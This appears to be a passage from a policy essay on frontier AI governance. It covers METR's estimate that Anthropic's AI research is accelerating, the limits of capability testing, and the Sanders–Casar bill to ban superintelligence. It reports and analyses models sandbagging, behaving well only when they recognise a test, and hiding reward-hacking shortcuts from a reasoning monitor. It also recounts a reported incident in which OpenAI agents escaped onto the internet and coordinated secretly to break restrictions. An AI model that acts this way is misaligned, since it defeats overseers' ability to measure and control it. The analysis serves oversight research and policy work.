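METR then tried to measure the acceleration from inside the company, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

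The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
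| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

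The causal condition is harder to check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

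Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, complains that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts. He also observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those.

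The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's threshold concerns "AI aggregate capabilities", and faster growth in the index can't show whether the index has construct validity as a measure of those capabilities. Two weeks later, METR staff reported the same difficulty with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the relevant abilities as growing fast and getting harder to measure.

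Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is a close call. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Because the threshold is exactly two, a trivial difference in the estimate determines whether it counts as crossed, and the public statement hid how close the estimate was.

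METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

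Cotra has the better reading of the policy. The threshold requires that the company observe or expect a doubling, but it need only be plausible that automation is a substantial cause. METR's best guesses come close to meeting the numerical condition and easily meet the causal one. Crossing the threshold would oblige Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, and would call for tighter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. These precautions are less burdensome than a pause, so there is little reason to wait for a more precise estimate before taking them.

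### Weak tests

Every decision so far has relied on how models performed in tests, and a test can easily understate what a model can do. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test, and a different harness raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. Poor elicitation produces a low score, which is disappointing for a company that wants to show off its model but reassuring for one that wants to show its model is safe.

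In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its safety policy and acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model tries a task several times and the tester keeps the best attempt. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underrated its models.

The effect can be large, however. Suppose a model writes a working attack in 20% of its attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), which may be all they need. Attackers also have months after release to improve their methods, while the company may have had a couple of weeks.

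Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model better tools, training it further on similar tasks, or paying outsiders who are good at getting results from it. They can never show that nobody will find a better method, but if skilled people search for a long time and find none, that is decent evidence.

### Models that recognise a test

More testing effort helps less if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Regulators measured the exhaust accurately but wrongly concluded that the cars would pollute as little on the road. A language model trained on many artificial tasks may learn to tell them from real ones without anyone programming it to.

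A model might deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework lists it as a subject for research. A model might also behave well during a test of its honesty and less well in ordinary use. Behaving well during a test is easier than sandbagging convincingly, because the model only has to do what its testers plainly want, rather than fail in a way that looks natural.

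Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" and that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company thinks. In its policy, Anthropic asks for very high standards of evidence once AI does much of a company's research, because AI may then also produce much of the evidence about its own safety. The risk report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude.

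High scores on dangerous tasks are still useful evidence, because a model can't easily fake an ability it lacks. Opus 4 and Astra did well enough on such tasks to prompt action. The doubt is mainly about low scores and good conduct, which companies rely on when they decide that a model needs no further safeguards.

### Looking inside

Evidence from inside a model could help here, because it might reveal that the model had recognised a test even if its answers did not. Under its policy, Anthropic already plans to make mechanistic interpretability a meaningful part of its alignment assessments. In a check published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers looked for internal activity that represented being in a fake or test scenario, and then suppressed it. The model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on recognising them.

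This check is useful but has the same limits as the experiment on Texas and California. Suppressing one pattern of activity may disturb others, and researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found. A check like this can give a company reason to distrust a good result, but passing it doesn't yet establish that a model is safe.

Google's proposed monitor relies on a model's written reasoning, which is easier to read than its internal activity, but training can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which could have looked like success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%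 to 36.4%.

Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution should apply to other internal evidence. If a company trained a model until an interpretability check stopped finding signs of deception, the result might be an honest model or one whose deception the check could no longer detect. A threshold that depended on the check would give the company a strong incentive to train this way. Internal evidence is therefore more trustworthy when it is available to the people deciding on safeguards but isn't used in training.

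### Margins and the cost of caution

Until better evidence exists, a company can allow for error by acting before a model reaches the danger point. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that its tests should provide warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In the 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques.

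A fixed buffer also lasts less time as progress speeds up. According to estimates used in the debate over compute thresholds, training compute doubles about every six months, and the compute needed for a given ability halves about every eight. Together, these trends would use up a sixfold margin in about nine months. At twice that pace, it would last less than five months, which is shorter than the longest interval Anthropic's current policy allows between risk reports. The policy requires extra analysis when a much more capable model arrives between reports.

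The alternative is the rule Anthropic applied to Opus 4, which requires stronger safeguards unless the company can rule the ability out. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the best access to the model, and makes uncertainty a reason for caution. It also produces more false alarms. In the earlier example of a hacking test, a threshold of 80 caught 8 of the 10 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones. If the regulator lowered the threshold to 60 to allow for weak elicitation, it might catch the other 2 dangerous models along with 20 more harmless ones, and 29 of the 39 alarms would then be false.

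The false alarms are probably acceptable if a company only has to add a classifier after each alarm. But if it has to stop development, 29 companies will have stopped unnecessarily. Every company will also have a strong reason to argue that its model is an exception, and the people making that argument will be the ones who ran the tests.

As models improve, it may become impossible to rule out the ability in any new model, and the rule would then apply to all of them. Anthropic moved in this direction when it found the research threshold hard to assess. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

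## The US bill to ban artificial superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Companies decide how to respond when a model crosses a threshold in their own safety frameworks, but Sanders and Casar want to make crossing the threshold a crime. The bill has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

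The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and also proposed a "corporate death penalty".

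### Matching people or beating them

Sanders and Casar issued that summary almost three weeks before the bill. It defines superintelligence as AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill itself sets a higher bar, requiring a system to beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only equalled people would therefore be superintelligent under the summary but not under the bill as Stan describes it.

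Both bars are low for superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the word generally refers to AI that surpasses even AGI. DeepMind's scale reserves it for systems that outperform every human, and calls a system "Competent AGI" if it does as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. Competent AGI would already be illegal under the summary's definition. The objection that the ban covers human-level AI is therefore correct about the summary, but whether it is correct about the bill depends on which humans a system has to outperform.

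Suppose a court accepts a list of 100 tasks, and a model outperforms a typical adult at 80 of them, a typical professional at 45 and the best person alive at 10. The model is illegal if the comparison is with a typical adult, because it wins at most tasks, but legal if the comparison is with a typical professional or the best person alive. Under the summary's wording, which requires only a broad range of tasks, 45 would surely be enough and 10 very different ones might be.

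GPT-6 Astra almost certainly meets the summary's test. It learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and leading models had beaten PhD-level experts at difficult science questions before its release. We can't determine whether it exceeds people in most domains until someone lists the domains and specifies which people to compare it with.

The bill would also make it legally riskier for a company to boast about its AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, which Greg Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. That remark carried little legal risk when he made it, but under the ban a prosecutor could quote it as evidence that OpenAI knew what it had built.

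### Systems that somebody could easily modify

The summary's clause about modification closes a loophole. OpenAI launched Astra with restrictions that stopped it from writing programs to exploit security flaws. If the ban covered only the abilities a system exhibits, a developer could similarly train a model to refuse half the tasks in a test of superintelligence, and the model would be legal even if the developer could quickly restore the missing abilities.

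However, the clause makes a model's legal status depend on what other people know how to do with it. A different harness, the software used to run a model, sharply raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. A company could deploy a legal model in January and be breaking the law by June, without changing the model, because someone else had published a better harness.

Astra probably meets the summary's test without any modification, so the clause on "easy" modification makes little difference to it. The clause matters more for weaker models that anyone can download and retrain. The summary doesn't limit how much money, time or skill an "easy" modification may take, so the status of these models can't be determined.

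### The power to disempower humanity

A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition covers narrow systems that the comparison with people would miss. For example, an AI that could only design and spread viruses would be worse than humans at most tasks but might still be able to kill everyone.

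The bill's definition is behavioural, but nobody can run an experiment to test whether a system could disempower humanity. Examiners can measure some of the necessary abilities, such as hacking, but they have to predict whether the system could combine them and overcome human resistance. Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, but breaking into well-protected computers is still far from disempowering humanity, so Astra probably doesn't meet the bill's definition.

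Who bears the burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous ability. In a criminal trial, however, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could disempower humanity, which would be nearly impossible before it had tried.

Roll Call reports that companies would have to submit plans to the new department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before releasing a system to the public. An official reviewing an application can ask for evidence and refuse permission if the evidence is weak, so a definition too vague to support a conviction might still work for licensing.

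The summary also includes disempowering humanity by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". A system that ran an effective propaganda campaign might undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity, so a court would have to decide how much the reference to disempowering humanity limits what counts as undermining the government.

### Six precursors

The bill would also ban some systems that are not superintelligent. Del Schlangen explains in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them.

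Schlangen identifies two of the six banned abilities: automating or greatly accelerating AI research, and getting around restrictions and hacking into computers. Roll Call names three more: deceiving humans, modifying its own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gave as an example of a banned ability in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

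| Precursor | Kind of definition | Does GPT-6 Astra have it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Behaviour, or outcome if the test is the pace of research | Yes, if automating part of the work is enough |
| Hacking past restrictions | Behaviour | Yes |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour, measured by what users can then do | Undecidable without a baseline |
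| Deceiving humans | Behaviour, or mechanism if it requires intent | Yes, unless it requires intent |
| Modifying its own functions | Mechanism | Undecidable until someone defines "functions" |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probable) | Behaviour | Probably, if the ability alone is enough |

If "could lead to" is a separate condition, every row requires a prediction about whether that capability could lead to superintelligence. A developer would then have a good defence in some cases, since helping a terrorist to make nerve gas is dangerous but doesn't obviously bring superintelligence any closer. If being on the list is enough, nobody has to make that prediction, and the word "precursor" is misleading.

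On a purely behavioural reading, deceiving people means making them believe something false. GPT-5 did this in most of its Turing tests, but ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, also did it in some, and Sanders and Casar presumably don't want to imprison people for possessing ELIZA. Requiring intent would exclude ELIZA, but a prosecutor would then need evidence of what was going on inside a model, which interpretability research can't yet supply reliably.

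Whether a system has modified itself depends on what counts as part of the system, which was also a problem for the AGI Score. Astra wrote programs to help it play ARC Prize's games, but they left its parameters unchanged. If a court counted those programs as a change to Astra's "functions", it would have to ban almost any model that can write and run software.

The scope of the entry on shutdown commands depends on whether it covers every model with the capacity to resist shutdown or only models disposed to do so. Block used the same distinction between capacity and disposition to deal with machines that pretend to be unintelligent. A model that can break into well-protected systems can probably disable a program meant to switch it off, whether or not it ever would. If the capacity is enough, the bill would ban a model with strong hacking skills even if it always obeyed shutdown commands.

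### Models already in use

Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw existing models. He cites the sponsors' own press release, which stated that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both traits. Whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research is debatable, even given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But Schlangen points out that the bill also covers automating research, without a word like "greatly" to set a minimum.

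GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A developer could reasonably reply that automating a quarter of the work is not automating "the process", but that reading would offer little reassurance to a company whose automated share was rising so fast.

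Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer that suspected its model had a listed trait and kept running it without checking might be guilty. That seems fair for weapons design, where good tests exist, but harsh for traits that experts can't agree how to recognise.

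The temporary pause instead uses training compute as a proxy for capability. According to Stan, it would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, start at once, and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The EU uses almost the same threshold to decide which models need closer study, and developers there can argue that a model is an exception. A false alarm does much more harm when it stops a project than when it leads to closer study. The largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, exceeds the threshold, although newer models are far more capable.

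The pause and the precursor ban would also apply to different models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the compute that would trigger the pause, but its owner would still break the law if the model displayed a single precursor. Casar told reporters, correctly, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of his hopes for medical breakthroughs. But the precursor ban has no minimum size, and a small biology model that helped to design medicines might also help to design a toxin.

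### The case for an early line

The sponsors treat the dangers as already real. Their announcement describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Sanders and Casar see the presence of some of the listed traits in current models as a reason to pass the bill.

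They also present it as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if a model became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar argues that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". In 2026, before any model had triggered its promise to pause, Anthropic weakened that promise, which supports his argument.

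In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026) calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of "waiting for another warning shot". A petition on Resistbot, a service for writing to politicians, attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the similar argument that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Yampolskiy adds that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation.

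He is right about that, but such laws work best when a company can get the experts' ruling before it risks a penalty, as a drug company does when it applies for approval. The bill has a similar process for advanced AI in general, and the same experts could rule on whether a model is superintelligent or has a precursor. If a company could be prosecuted only for ignoring such a ruling, the bill would keep its early line with much less uncertainty.

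The argument about timing is stronger. It justifies banning some systems that are not superintelligent, because a ban that starts exactly where systems become dangerous leaves no room for error. How much room to leave depends on how likely it is that the ban would miss a dangerous system, and how bad that would be. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade. Better wording will not settle the disagreement over where to draw the line, because people who share MIRI's view will accept banning a great many harmless systems to avoid missing one dangerous one, while people who think the risk is tiny will object to losing useful models.

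Some employees of AI companies side with the sponsors. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Others take the danger seriously but have doubts about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting the problem but called for "a more measured approach".

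### Test first, or cap compute

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a less drastic bill a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing programme, but would not ban superintelligence. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up the programme, and companies that refused to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day.

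The Hawley–Blumenthal bill describes superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition in most domains, and might modify itself in ways that escape human control. The self-modification criterion is much narrower here than in the list of precursors because the modification has to threaten human control, but the word "might" still makes the criterion partly a prediction.

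A vague definition matters less in this bill because nobody would go to prison over it. The text on Congress.wiki requires the testing programme to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including possible nationalisation. They could revise their understanding of the term as they learned more. Developers would know whether they had to take part from how much compute they used.

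MIRI has proposed an international treaty that would cap the compute used for training. The treaty's aim is close to that of Sanders and Casar, but enforcing a cap does not require anyone to recognise superintelligence.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Line | Work done by the definition of superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Building or deploying superintelligence, and any system with a precursor | Mainly behaviour, with a compute line for the pause | Decides what is a crime |
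| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment without federal testing | Compute | Guides what officials study |
| MIRI's proposed treaty | Large training runs | Compute | None |

A compute cap suits a treaty because governments that distrust each other can agree on a number more easily than on what counts as deceiving humans. They could also try to enforce the cap by tracking chips, although no government can yet independently verify how much compute a developer has used. Casar says some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, and the negotiators might need a simpler definition than the bill's.

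A cap has the same weakness as any compute threshold meant to catch a fixed ability. As training methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research into better methods. Restricting research would raise the question of definition again, because someone would have to decide which research counts.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

In November 2026, Casar posted "Ban RSI", calling for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. When the interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But Schlangen found that the term "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in that bill, without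 a definition.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would leave other routes to superintelligence open. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists it as one of four, along with scaling up models and data, new technological paradigms, and better coordination among AI agents. These routes can overlap, since an AI system doing research might discover a new paradigm. The reason to single out recursive self-improvement is speed, as GovAI warns that a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better successors could compress years of progress into months.

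The ability to do AI research is easy enough to define by behaviour, because an examiner can give a model a research task and see whether it succeeds. But a model can have that ability without ever using it to improve anything. Under its first precursor, the bill would ban the ability itself, including in many models that a laboratory uses only to fix bugs.

Recursive self-improvement happens over several generations of AI systems. One system helps build a better one, which is then better at building the next. No test of a single finished model can reveal this, because people could have built the same model without AI. The definition therefore has to cover how a laboratory produced a series of models.

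One could instead try to define recursive self-improvement by its outcome, using the pace of progress. Suppose two laboratories each take 12 months to build their first model. At laboratory A, each model speeds up the research, so the next takes only 70% as long. The second model takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 4.1. Laboratory B buys a coding assistant that halves its development time, so each of its later models takes 6 months. Only A is improving recursively, but B finishes its fourth model after 30 months, slightly before A, and A does not take the lead until the fifth.

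A regulator who compared the gaps between models could notice the difference sooner, because A's gaps keep shrinking while B's stay the same. The regulator still would not know the cause, because extra chips or staff could also shorten the gaps. METR needed weeks of access to Anthropic's staff and records to estimate how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI.

A workable ban would probably have to directly regulate how laboratories develop AI. For example, a law could bar a laboratory from letting AI systems design and start a training run for a successor unless a named person had reviewed the design, and could require the laboratory to keep records that inspectors could check. This is closer to a mechanistic definition, applied to an organisation instead of a model. A manager could get around the rule by approving every design without reading it, so inspectors might also need to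 limit how much compute AI agents may use for their own experiments.
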